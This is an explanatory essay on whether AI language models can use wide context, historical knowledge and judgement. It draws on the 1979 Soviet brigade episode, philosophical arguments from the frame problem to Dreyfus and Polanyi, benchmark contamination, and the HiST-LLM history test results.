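# Can AI systems use wide context and knowledge of the past in judgement?

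## What the objection claims

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. These models write working software, solve hard mathematical problems and answer questions on almost any subject, but many people still refuse to call them generally intelligent. A common reason is that the models seem to lack a broad grasp of context and a working knowledge of history, and so cannot judge a matter as an experienced person can.

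Some versions of the objection are stronger than others. The University of Auckland's *Artificial intelligence's limited 'intelligence'* (2026) grants that present AI seems to meet most of a common definition of intelligence, which ranges from acquiring knowledge to adapting to new environments, but argues that recognition is not understanding. An older opinion piece, Scientific American's *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, says that machines lack judgement. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the strongest claim in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, that general intelligence is mathematically impossible for machines. Their position belongs with the philosophical accounts of background knowledge.

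Even the everyday version of the objection combines several claims. An episode in American foreign policy that did not involve computers makes them easier to distinguish.

### The Soviet brigade in Cuba

In late July 1979 Senator Richard Stone of Florida told President Carter of rumours that the Soviet Union had combat troops in Cuba. Stone said this would violate agreements that followed the 1962 missile crisis, if it was true. Satellite photographs confirmed Soviet units on the island. Senator Frank Church, who faced a hard re-election fight, demanded that they leave immediately. SALT II, the arms treaty that Carter was trying to get through the Senate, then lost support, and he withdrew it after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

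A reviewer in The New York Review of Books retold the story from *Thinking in Time*, a handbook for decision makers by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught a course for public officials at Harvard. What to do about the troops depended on when they had arrived, which nobody had thought to ask. In 1962 Kennedy had asked Moscow to withdraw its troops, but he let the matter drop when the Soviets balked, so the troops broke no agreement. Carter's secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, later wrote that the unit had almost certainly been in Cuba continuously since 1962.

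The CIA was less sure at the time. In September 1979, its director, Stansfield Turner, wrote in *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Turner to President Carter* that the agency had too little data to date the unit's arrival. The unit might have been there since 1962, or it might have arrived or grown between 1975 and 1977. Even that uncertain estimate would have undercut the idea of a fresh provocation, because both possibilities were at least two years in the past.

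### Five claims

Officials in 1979 went wrong in at least five ways, and critics of AI accuse language models of each of them.

The simplest claim is that models lack historical facts. Officials in Washington did not know when the troops had arrived, and a model with no record of what Kennedy asked for in 1962 would have a similar gap in its knowledge.

A model might have the facts and still be unable to reason from within a past period, that is, to work out what people at the time meant, could have known and took for granted. Stone read the settlement of 1962 as if it had covered every Soviet soldier. A smaller case shows the difference between knowing a fact and reasoning with it. Under the *Calendar (New Style) Act 1750*, 2 September 1752 in Britain was followed directly by 14 September. Many people know that eleven days were skipped. If a lease from 1750 made rent due on 29 September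 1752, a tenant who paid on 10 October was not late, because section 6 of the Act kept older debts on the same natural day as before, which the new calendar called 10 October.

Critics also claim that models fail to use information they are given. Turner's memorandum records that in August 1978 the CIA told the president in his daily brief that a Soviet ground unit might have been training in Cuba since 1977. Yet a year later the administration treated the unit as a new arrival. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tests models for a similar failure with everyday questions. Each prompt states the fact that should settle the answer, but also contains a salient cue that can lead the model to a different one.

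The objection also claims that models do not retain what they learn. The unit's presence had "faded from the institutional memories of the intelligence agencies", in Vance's words, though old files still mentioned it. A chatbot has much the same problem if it learns a firm's rules on Monday and starts Tuesday's conversation without them.

The last claim is that models do not weigh information well in decisions, and that knowing more facts doesn't fix this. According to the same reviewer, no president was a more avid amateur historian than Harry Truman, but Truman applied history badly in Korea. In 1950 he took the 1930s as his guide, and after driving the invaders back he sent his forces on into the North, which brought China into the war. Neustadt and May point out that even on Truman's own analogy, the aim should have been to repel the invasion and restore the border.

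The people in these stories were experienced, which is a problem for the objection. If the standard is to judge as an experienced person does, a test needs to compare the model with experienced people, because some of them would also have forgotten the brigade.

### Context, history and judgement

Engineers use "context" in a narrow sense. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it as the tokens (words or pieces of words) that a model takes as input when it produces an answer. This is supplied context, meaning information that a person or program gives the model at the time of use.

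Critics usually mean something wider, the unwritten context that people in a workplace or a period know and act on but have not put in any document the model sees. In 1979 Dean Rusk and Robert McNamara, who had been Kennedy's secretaries of state and defense, could have corrected the White House by telephone, but nobody called them. Anthropic warns engineers about a small version of the same mistake, writing instructions that falsely assume shared context.

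The distinction affects who gets the blame. A model that ignores a memo it was given has failed, but if nobody wrote the memo, a newly hired expert would probably fail too, at least on the first day. In that case, it is fairer to judge the model by whether it detects that information is missing and requests it.

Historical knowledge here covers both what happened and how people understood it at the time. Judgement means deciding what matters in a particular case when no rule settles it. In Neustadt and May's drill for judgement, before acting, officials list what is known, what is unclear and what they merely presume, and then list the similarities and differences between the present case and whatever past case has come to mind. The administration should have listed the brigade's arrival date as unclear, but it had presumed a date without noticing.

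Unlike narrow competence, general competence carries over to tasks and settings that a system was not prepared for. In Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the core of understanding as being reliable and "doing the right thing in a new situation". The distinction between general and narrow competence matters more for machines than for people. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that skill at one task often predicts a person's skill at similar tasks, but that this inference is much less safe for present AI. Putting a number on generality is a separate problem, which measures across many tasks try to solve.

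### Where a model can hold information

"Does the model know about the brigade?" is an ambiguous question, because a model can hold information in four quite different ways.

An AI model can hold knowledge of the past in its weights, the numbers set during training. As The Yale Review describes it, the model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. A separate program then adjusts the weights so that the actual next word becomes more probable. Repeated across a vast body of text, this process encodes a great deal of information about the world in the weights. The model can use that information immediately, without documents or a search. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes this knowledge as solid on frequent, well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche. Correcting a single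 fact is also hard, because no one place in the weights holds it.

The context window is the text a model can read at one time, including the question, any documents and its own earlier output. It suits the particulars of a case, because a model given Turner's memorandum has the exact wording. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Models overview* listed windows of one million tokens for two of its models and 200,000 for a smaller one. Filling a large window also has drawbacks. In the usual design every token can draw on every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of token pairs. Anthropic warns that recall gets less accurate as the window fills, and advises engineers to supply the smallest set of tokens that will do the job. The model also loses the contents of the window when the conversation ends.

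Retrieval gets around the size limit by searching a larger store and inserting only the passages that look relevant. In one common form, software converts the question and each passage into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then fetches the closest matches before the model starts. In another, the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. It keeps a list of file names or links and opens them as needed. Either way, the archive can be very large and up to date. The hard part is knowing what to look for. Agencies in 1979 had old files on the brigade, but nobody was in the habit of asking the agencies historical questions, and a search for "Soviet threat, 1979" would not have helped much. Searching during the task is also slower, and an agent can fill its window with the results of failed searches.

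Finally, a model can keep notes in a file outside its context window and read them back later, perhaps in a new session. A related technique, compaction, summarises a conversation that is close to the window's limit and starts afresh from the summary. In Anthropic's example, Claude kept maps and tallies across thousands of steps of a Pokémon game and went back to them after its window had been cleared. Notes make long projects possible, but they require choosing what to keep, and Anthropic concedes that aggressive summarising can lose a subtle detail whose importance only shows later.

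So "models do not retain" can mean several things. One is that ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, which is true but not very informative. A much better question is whether a model with a good notebook retains what it needs. The answer depends partly on the harness, the software that manages the model's tools and decides what stays in its context window.

### Cutoffs and contamination

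A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training text contains nothing. People keep writing about any given month for years afterwards, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered. Anthropic therefore publishes two dates. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, its overview gave January 2026 as the end of the training data and August 2025 as the end of reliable knowledge. But Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* mixes the two, giving the reliable-knowledge date for Sonnet 4.6 and the training-data date for the smaller Haiku 4.5 under the same wording.

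Outsiders can estimate a model's training cutoff. *Dated Data* (2024) measures how well a model predicts newspaper articles from each month. When the articles become harder to predict, the training data has probably run out. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models with questions about dated events to find the point where their answers get worse. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it reports a declared cutoff of July 2024 and a measured one of September 2023. The model itself gave September 2021 when asked, which suggests that asking a model is a poor way to find its cutoff.

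Cutoffs matter because training text can contain test questions or answers, a problem called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Training data may include the test's own public files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through the questions. Developers may add similar questions in later training, sometimes on purpose to raise a score. Filters that look for exact copies miss paraphrases and translations.

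In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish two degrees of contamination. In test-data contamination, the model has already seen the test question, or a near copy, and can answer from memory. In task contamination, it has seen many questions of the same type. They suggest that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can complete the next by following a familiar pattern.

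One sign of contamination, meaning that a model saw the test questions during training, is a score that drops on questions published after its training data ends. The Yale Review gives the example of GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes a similar drop on competition problems. Such a drop is strong evidence but not quite proof, because the later problems might be harder. Landgrebe and Smith describe another check, which hides one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. A model that succeeds has probably seen the question, because understanding the subject isn't enough to work out which wrong answers an examiner invented. Landgrebe and Smith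 claim that contamination can rarely be ruled out, which seems right, but not that every high score is contaminated.

The objection does not damage all five claims equally. If the claim is that models lack historical facts, the test is meant to measure recall, and the only worry is that a model might remember the exam and little else. If the claim is about reasoning, a remembered answer is worthless as evidence. Exams written for people make this worse because, as The Yale Review notes, they rest on the unstated assumption that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. The problem is especially hard to avoid in history because testers cannot create new past events after a model's training cutoff, the way a programmer can write new problems. They have to find obscure sources, write new questions about old events, or control what goes into the training text.

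A model can also be right for the wrong reason on a question it has never seen. For example, someone who wants to wash their car might ask whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The question doesn't state this requirement, but it is hardly unwritten context in the sense above, because plenty of ordinary text implies it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) treats such cases as a gap between having knowledge and using it.

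Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that answering "drive" doesn't prove much either, because a model might say it to every question of this kind. So they ask each question twice, changing one fact the second time. In the second version, the person might only want to buy a gift card at the car wash, so walking is fine. Their measure, selectivity, is S = p_A − p_R, where p_A is the probability that the model says "drive" when the car is needed and p_R is the probability that it says "drive" when the car is not needed. A model that always says "drive" scores 100% on the usual version of the test, but its selectivity is 1 − 1 = 0.

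Each of the five claims therefore calls for its own kind of evidence, and each kind has its own way of misleading.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Models lack historical facts | Closed-book examinations, where the model answers from its weights alone | Exam questions in the training text |
| They cannot reason from within a past period | Work with historical sources; models trained only on old text | Hindsight that the weights already hold |
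| They fail to use information they are given | Long documents, unfamiliar rules, paired questions | A default answer that happens to be right |
| They do not retain it | Tests across several sessions; long projects in real workplaces | A harness that helps or hinders the model |
| They do not weigh it well in decisions | Forecasts checked against events; rulings compared with those of judges; office work | Outcomes the model has already read about; no human results for comparison |

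## Philosophical arguments that context is hard for machines

Long before language models existed, philosophers argued that machines could not handle context. Four of their arguments are still used in the debate, usually in shortened form. Most of them were about programs that stored knowledge as sentences and applied explicit rules to it. Language models don't work that way, so to judge whether each argument applies to them, we need to know which premise depended on explicit rules and whether the rest of the argument holds without it.

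### The frame problem

In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, two pioneers of logic-based AI, tried to prove the obvious claim that a man who looks up a friend's number in the phone book and dials it will then talk to the friend. The proof failed because nothing in their premises ruled out that the man's telephone would vanish while he was reading the phone book, or that the friend would no longer be at home. McCarthy and Hayes had to add those assumptions by hand, and they saw that every further action would need more of them.

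The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* has a simpler example with two rules. Painting an object gives it the new colour, and moving an object puts it in the new position. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, logic alone can't settle whether it is still blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour. The remedy is to add "frame axioms", each stating that one kind of action does not change one kind of property. With M kinds of action and N kinds of property there are M × N pairs, and nearly all of them need an axiom. This example needs two axioms (2 × 2 − 2). If a program has 100 kinds of action, and each changes just one of 1,000 properties, its programmer has to write 99,900 axioms (100 × 1,000 − 100).

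The technical argument has three premises. A program contains only the information that its sentences state or imply. Most actions leave most things unchanged, but logic doesn't imply this. Stating separately each thing an action leaves unchanged takes far too many sentences. Ordinary logic is therefore an impractical way to describe a changing world. This conclusion is fairly modest, and logicians have since worked around it by building logics in which a program can infer by default that nothing has changed unless there is evidence that it has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

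Running such a program also takes computing time. Suppose a kitchen robot tracks the position, colour, temperature, cleanliness and owner of 40 objects, which makes 200 facts. It also tracks which object rests on which, adding 40 × 39 = 1,560 statements of the form "x is on y", each true or false. When the robot carries a tray with a cup and a spoon on it from the counter to the table, five statements change. The three objects have new positions, "the tray is on the counter" becomes false, and "the tray is on the table" becomes true. A planner that must not miss a change checks all 1,760 statements to find those five. With 4,000 objects, it would check about 16 million.

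Programmers usually took a shortcut that the AI researcher Drew McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy. The program updates what an action is known to change and leaves everything else as it was. This takes little computation, but if a robot carries a tray with a cup on it away from the counter, and the description of the action mentions only the tray, the robot's records will still show the cup at the counter.

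Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* illustrates this problem with a fable about three robots. The first learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon. The robot knew this but didn't infer that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb goes off just after the robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. They build a third that can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but the bomb goes off while the robot is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant ones to ignore. Dennett concludes that the designers need a system that ignores most of what it knows without first going through it all.

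That is a much wider problem than the one McCarthy and Hayes had. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes it as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" manage to respond to relevance when relevance depends on context. The philosopher Jerry Fodor pressed it hardest. As he and others developed it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To act sensibly, an agent has to use the relevant facts and ignore the rest.
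2. Any fact might turn out to be relevant, and which ones are depends on the context. If a robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now easy to fill. If its job is to clean the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare.
3. Recognising the context already requires picking out relevant facts.
4. A program can't check everything in time, and a rule for each context would need another rule for recognising the context, and so on without end.
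5. Therefore no program that reasons over stored sentences will match the human sense of relevance.

Fast search does not solve this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to think of searching for both. The agencies had the same problem in 1979 with their old files on the Soviet brigade.

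Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls the connection between the wide problem and the original one superficial. Also, if the argument showed that no physical system could have a sense of relevance, it would show that people can't have one either, yet they plainly do. Dennett concludes that this is "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI". He adds that clever people overlook obvious flaws in their plans all the time, and get by partly because they check their progress as they go.

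The technical problem mostly doesn't apply to language models, because a model keeps no list of 1,760 statements and has no axioms to multiply. Premises 4 and 5 also assume stored sentences and rules for selecting among them. Some philosophers argue that the problem arises for neural networks as well, but it is much weaker there. Premise 1 still applies, since any agent has to use the right knowledge at the right moment.

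Another of Dennett's arguments seems to apply directly to systems trained to predict. Even if the second robot had perfect probabilities for everything, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb stays on the wagon when the wagon moves, it would still have to find that number among all the others in time. This is a good objection to a system that stores probabilities and relies on a separate mechanism to search them. A language model computes its probabilities afresh for the text it is given, and picking out what matters is part of that computation. It can still pick badly, as the models that recommend walking to the car wash do. Dennett wrote that "a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff, for all its knowledge of cliffs". But testers can now measure how often such failures happen, and the possibility of failure no longer proves that machines cannot pick out what matters.

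The philosophers' own examples are a risky test of whether models can handle the frame problem, and the paired car-wash questions are better evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) rewrites the frame problem as an ordinary-language prompt for current models. But philosophers have discussed the classic cases in print for decades, so a model could produce a good answer from memory. A good written answer about a robot also doesn't show that the model could get the battery out of the room.

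### Dreyfus and the background

Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT in the 1960s, regarded the frame problem as a sign that the whole approach was wrong. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that Marvin Minsky, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million facts about everyday objects to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought that storing facts was easier than knowing which ones matter in a given situation. Minsky later proposed "frames", outlines of typical situations such as a birthday party that list the facts that normally matter there. But a program has to recognise a birthday party before it can use the outline, and Dreyfus argued that it would need another frame to do that.

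*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, takes up Martin Heidegger's example of a hammer. Someone who uses a hammer exercises a skill in a setting of other tools, purposes and social roles. Neither the skill nor the setting has to exist in the person's head as a set of facts. The brothers suspected that common sense about liquids and solids is similar. A child who plays with them every day for years learns how to respond to typical cases, and there may be no underlying theory to write down.

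The argument is that people understand everyday situations through skills and concerns that nobody can turn into facts and rules. On this view, AI programs will fail at everyday understanding however many facts they hold, because they have only facts and rules. Starting with toy worlds and joining them together would not help either. SHRDLU, a well-known program from around 1970, obeyed typed commands about a simplified world of blocks. The Dreyfus brothers replied that the worlds of business or the theatre make sense only against a background of human concerns, which a toy world leaves out.

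AI researchers reacted badly to Dreyfus's argument. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) accused him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none existed. That is a fair complaint about the premise that nobody can turn skills into rules, because Dreyfus supported it with examples and a record of failed attempts but never proved it.

The chess stories told against Dreyfus are less fair. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked them against his 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Dreyfus had reported that one program lost to a ten-year-old novice. By the 1990s the press was reporting that he had claimed no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. He did lose to an MIT program in 1967, and his report did list chess among "uncomputable" games. But the report also granted that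 a computer can in principle solve any problem whose data and rules are explicit, which includes chess.

Language models contradict the premise that AI programs have only facts and rules. Nobody wrote down the rules of everyday physics for them, and their training is closer to the child playing with water than to Minsky's lists. The Dreyfus brothers partly anticipated this. They wrote that taking account of the background "may well require pattern recognition", and complained that researchers had treated pattern recognition as less important than thinking. The progress of language models therefore supports Dreyfus's criticism of the AI of his day but removes his main reason for expecting machines to fail.

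The argument that context depends on human concerns is harder to dismiss. Dreyfus (1992) titles one chapter of *What Computers Still Can't Do* "The Situation as a Function of Human Needs". A room, for example, looks different to someone who is hungry or late. In 2007 Dreyfus criticised even AI that drew on Heidegger's ideas, including a game-playing program by Phil Agre, because the programmers had decided in advance what could be relevant and the program learned nothing new. A language model has no fixed list of what can be relevant. But it does not get hungry or run late, and it learns what matters to people from what they have written.

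Dreyfus's successors disagree about whether that is enough. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that it isn't. It claims that models make things up because they are designed to imitate, in language, the web of relations that gives things meaning for people, but have no existence of their own to ground it. This diagnosis may be correct, but it yields no error rate, so a hospital can't use it to work out whether next year's model will make up fewer facts than this year's, or fewer than a tired registrar. Schuering and Schmid (2024), in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, argue instead that hybrid AI, which combines learning with explicit symbols, is getting closer to disproving Dreyfus.

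### Knowing more than one can tell

The Dreyfus brothers quote a remark by Leibniz that the most important skills in the trades and professions were "as yet unwritten". Leibniz thought that people could write them up as a more complicated kind of theory. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, did not. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). People can recognise one face among a thousand without knowing how. Polanyi argued that skilled people rely on clues they can't list, and that an explicit description captures only what they can list, so no description fully replaces the skill.

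The economist David Autor applied this argument to jobs in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Autor argued that a programmer has to spell out a task's steps to automate it, which people can't do for tasks they understand only tacitly. Such tasks therefore resist automation, while computers take over bookkeeping and other work that follows a procedure. His examples of tacit skill included cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl and writing a persuasive paragraph.

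The second example is now outdated, because language models write persuasive paragraphs even though nobody ever spelled out the steps. Autor had anticipated that a machine could learn a task from examples without anyone explaining it, but he doubted that this would go far enough. He suggested that a program that has seen thousands of pictures of chairs might mistake a traffic cone for a chair, whereas a person would think about what it is like to sit on the cone.

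The premise about spelling out steps has therefore failed, but Polanyi's observation about people stands. A system that learns from text can acquire tacit knowledge when the skill leaves a written record, even if the skilled person can't explain it. Millions of persuasive paragraphs record their writers' skill, but hardly any text records how people crack eggs or how a manager senses that a new colleague isn't ready to meet a client alone.

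### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, wrote *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) after machine learning had overtaken hand-written rules. He says computers are extremely good at "reckoning", by which he means calculation in a broad sense. Judgement, as he defines it, requires holding one's picture of a situation answerable to the situation itself, and caring whether the picture is right. He argues that existing systems don't judge, because they work on representations without any such commitment and their users supply the connection to the world.

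Smith's premises don't mention explicit rules, and he thought neural networks were an improvement on logic because the world doesn't come divided into labelled objects. Language models are therefore weaker evidence against his argument than against the others, but his is also the hardest to test. The everyday objection to AI uses "judgement" in a less demanding sense, and a system might have that kind of judgement without caring about anything. An analyst who dated the Soviet brigade correctly without caring about the work would have been as useful to Carter as a devoted one.

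Commitment in Smith's sense should still make some difference to behaviour. People who care whether they are right check again when a memo doesn't fit their theory, and they don't invent a source to fill a gap. A model that invents one shows roughly the failing Smith describes. But an agent that opens the file, runs the test and corrects its answer checks its output against something outside itself, whether or not it cares.

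Landgrebe and Smith (Barry Smith, a different philosopher) argue for a much stronger conclusion, that general intelligence is impossible for machines. They reason that human intelligence comes from a complex system, that mathematics can't model such systems well enough to reproduce what they do, and that a computer can run only mathematical models. The argument needs the further premise that a machine has to model what goes on in people's heads to do what people do. Chess programs and language models have both done a good deal without such a model. Landgrebe and Smith can answer that these abilities are narrow, but the dispute is then about how far the abilities carry over to other tasks, which mathematics won't settle.

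### Cyc and the Winograd schemas

Two engineering projects tested parts of these arguments. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand in a logical language. His staff entered facts that encyclopedias leave out because readers already know them. Lenat hoped that, with enough of these facts, the program could learn the rest by reading ordinary text. After more than a thousand person-years of work, Cyc held over 20 million rules and assertions. It found some commercial uses but never showed anything like general common sense.

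In an often-told story from Cyc's early years, the program had the information that people have no electrical parts. Told that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor, it asked whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. Each fact was reasonable, and a programmer could fix the case with one more rule, but the next case needed another. Dreyfus's prediction held up here, though a failed project can't show that a better-run one would have failed too.

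Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2012 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. A schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "big". The solver must decide what "it" refers to, which is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar doesn't determine the answer, so the solver seems to need background knowledge about putting things into other things. The designers also tried to avoid sentences that a solver could answer by word association, such as one about a racing car and a school bus where the word "fast" suggests the racing car.

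In the only contest, held in 2016, the best program got 58% right, not far above guessing. In 2019 a language model given extra training on around 40,000 similar problems got about 90%, roughly the level the challenge's designers had set for success. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Morgenstern, accepted this result but denied that the winning systems had common sense.

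There were reasons to change the standard after machines succeeded on the schemas, even though doing so looks bad. Some schemas had turned out to be solvable by word association. The problems had also been on the public web for years, so models may have seen them in training, and models could have learned the format from 40,000 practice problems. Even so, machines got such sentences right without anything like Cyc's explicit knowledge, which many people had believed they would need. Scores on the schemas can't show whether the ability extends to situations that don't look like schemas.

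### What text carries

One reply to Dreyfus starts from chess. Martin and Williams point to the "extended book" of 700,000 grandmaster games in IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Most people attributed the win to brute calculation, but Deep Blue also searched those games for the position it faced. If the position had come up before, the program gave a bonus to moves with a good record, based on how often they had been played, how strong the players were and how the games had ended. Sometimes it played the proven move without calculating.

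Dreyfus had considered only a few ways for a computer to play chess. It could follow every line of play, which is hopeless because there are at least 10^120 possible games. It could use a mathematical trick, as a machine at the 1951 Festival of Britain did to win the matchstick game nim. Or it could use rules of thumb that experts had put into words, but he argued that much of what experts know is never put into words. The extended book uses what the experts did without their explanations, a method Dreyfus had not considered. Martin and Williams suggest that ChatGPT does much the same with the written record of human activity, and that Dreyfus would have had to revise his critique to allow for it.

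This reply works very well for facts that people leave unwritten because they are too obvious. One of Dennett's examples is that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. People rarely write this down, but many recipes and stories make sense only if it is true, so a system that learns to predict those texts has plenty of evidence for it. The same is true of the facts about trophies and suitcases. Cyc's staff spent decades writing out facts like these, which ordinary text already implied.

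Learning from written records works much less well where nobody has written anything down. Deep Blue's book helped only in positions that some grandmaster had reached before, and in a new position the machine had to go back to calculating. A language model generalises far better than a lookup table, but it also learned what usually matters from cases that people recorded. Suppose everyone in an office knows that one important client hates email, but nobody has written this down. Text from a million other offices makes email look sensible. General common sense can't supply the missing fact, although a good assistant might think to ask. Field studies are needed to find out how much real work depends on this sort of knowledge.

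*Machines of Meaning* (2024) takes the rejoinder further, arguing that the old difficulty has returned as a "prediction frame problem" because models are limited to their training data and can't keep learning as language changes. This is too strong as stated, since a model can often use a new word correctly once a user defines it in a prompt, and notes can carry the definition over to the next session. But the right kind of test, as the paper's complaint implies, is to give a system something its training didn't cover and see how well it copes. François Chollet similarly defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

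Like people today, people in 1979 or 1752 left out what was too obvious to mention, and much of it is no longer obvious. Where enough of their writing survives, a model may be able to recover what they took for granted. Otherwise, it will tend to fill the gaps with recent assumptions, because most of its training text is recent.

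## Examinations in history

The claim that models lack historical facts is the easiest of the five to test, because an examiner can ask them factual questions. The results look contradictory. Models score near full marks on some history tests, but on another they score closer to chance than to a perfect score.

### A databank of past societies

The hardest of these closed-book tests comes from Seshat, a databank of past societies that researchers have been compiling since 2011. In 2024, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned about 36,000 of its entries into multiple-choice questions for *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*. Each question names a society, a range of dates and a trait, such as writing, shields or a hereditary elite. The four possible answers are always that the trait was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent. The "inferred"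 answers are for cases where direct evidence is thin but indirect evidence suggests that the trait was present or absent.

The questions cover more than 600 societies, most of them agrarian societies between about 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. One question is whether people in the Basin of Mexico used dogs in war between 6000 and 2001 BCE. The databank's answer is "absent", because a historian lists war dogs among the things the Spanish introduced in the sixteenth century. Another is whether Magadha, in northern India, had battle axes between 450 and 605 CE. The answer is "inferred present", because the traveller Hiuen Tsang reported that by the seventh century infantry in the region had drilled with axes for generations.

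The team tested seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in August 2024. The prompt told each model that it was a history expert, showed it four worked examples and asked for brief reasoning before the answer. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did best, with a balanced accuracy of 46.0%, and the smallest of Meta's Llama models did worst, with 33.6%. (One sentence in the paper gives the top score as 43.8%, but the abstract and the table of results both have 46%.)

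### What a score of 46% means

Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's scores on each kind of correct answer. First take the questions whose correct answer is "present" and work out what share of them the model got right. Do the same for the other three answers, then average the four shares:

B = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄) / 4

Balanced accuracy is useful here because the correct answers are unevenly distributed. "Present" is correct for 47% of the questions, "absent" for 20%, "inferred absent" for 17% and "inferred present" for 16%. A model that answered "present" every time would have a plain accuracy of 47% without knowing any history. Its balanced accuracy would be (100 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 25%, which is also the score for random guessing. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM*, a page that publishes each model's answers, gives GPT-4 Turbo a plain accuracy of 53%, only six points higher than always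 answering "present" would score.

The four-answer format also tests two abilities at once, knowing whether a trait existed and knowing how good the evidence for it is. A historian who always knew whether the trait existed but never used the "inferred" answers would get 67 of the 100 questions right, but her balanced accuracy would be (100 + 100 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50%. So a test-taker with excellent factual knowledge could in principle score 46%.

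The models had trouble with the facts themselves. When Hauser and colleagues scored them on presence against absence alone, where chance is 50%, the best model, GPT-4o, reached only 63.2%. On a scale where guessing is 0% and a perfect score is 100%, GPT-4 Turbo's score with four answers becomes (46 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 28%, and GPT-4o's score with two becomes (63.2 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 26%.

Yet Hauser and colleagues also report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.8% on the high-school world history questions in MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice tests. Both results are believable because a model's weights store often-repeated facts much better than rarely mentioned ones. High-school questions cover what thousands of textbooks repeat, whereas many Seshat entries rest on a few specialist works.

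### How much the test can prove

Hauser and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of experts. Peter Turchin, a co-author who has worked on Seshat for over a decade, goes further in Complexity Science Hub's *Can ChatGPT Pass a PhD-Level History Test?* and calls the results very poor "compared to humans". But Hauser and colleagues report no human scores. Many specialists compiled the Seshat databank over more than ten years, and they could consult books. A historian of Rome answering questions about the Chuuk Islands from memory would probably have to guess often too. Hauser and colleagues say that a human benchmark would be valuable.

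Some answers also depend on the databank's conventions. Its entry on whether Persian kings became gods after death says there is "no evidence" that they did, and gives the answer as "absent". Its entry on hereditary elites at Cahokia, in North America, between 450 and 600 CE also cites a lack of evidence, but gives the answer as "inferred absent". Someone who knew both societies well could easily lose a mark on one of these questions.

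Plain mistakes in the answer key are less of a worry. Experts had reviewed about 14,000 of the 36,000 entries, and in the team's experience such a review changes fewer than 5% of them. In the prompt as printed in the paper, the general instructions use the letter B for "absent", while the questions use it for "inferred present". The worked examples follow the questions, so most of the models' answers probably did too, but the models may have lost some marks because of the inconsistency.

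The biggest limitation of these scores is their age. Nobody seems to have published HiST-LLM scores for any model released in 2025 or 2026, and the Stanford AIMS Lab page lists only the original seven models. The team told Complexity Science Hub that it looked forward to testing newer models such as OpenAI's o3, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. But *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of such models, reports that nobody has systematically evaluated them on historical tasks. The 46% is therefore a finding about AI in 2024, and anyone who applies it to present AI is guessing.

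### Regions and periods

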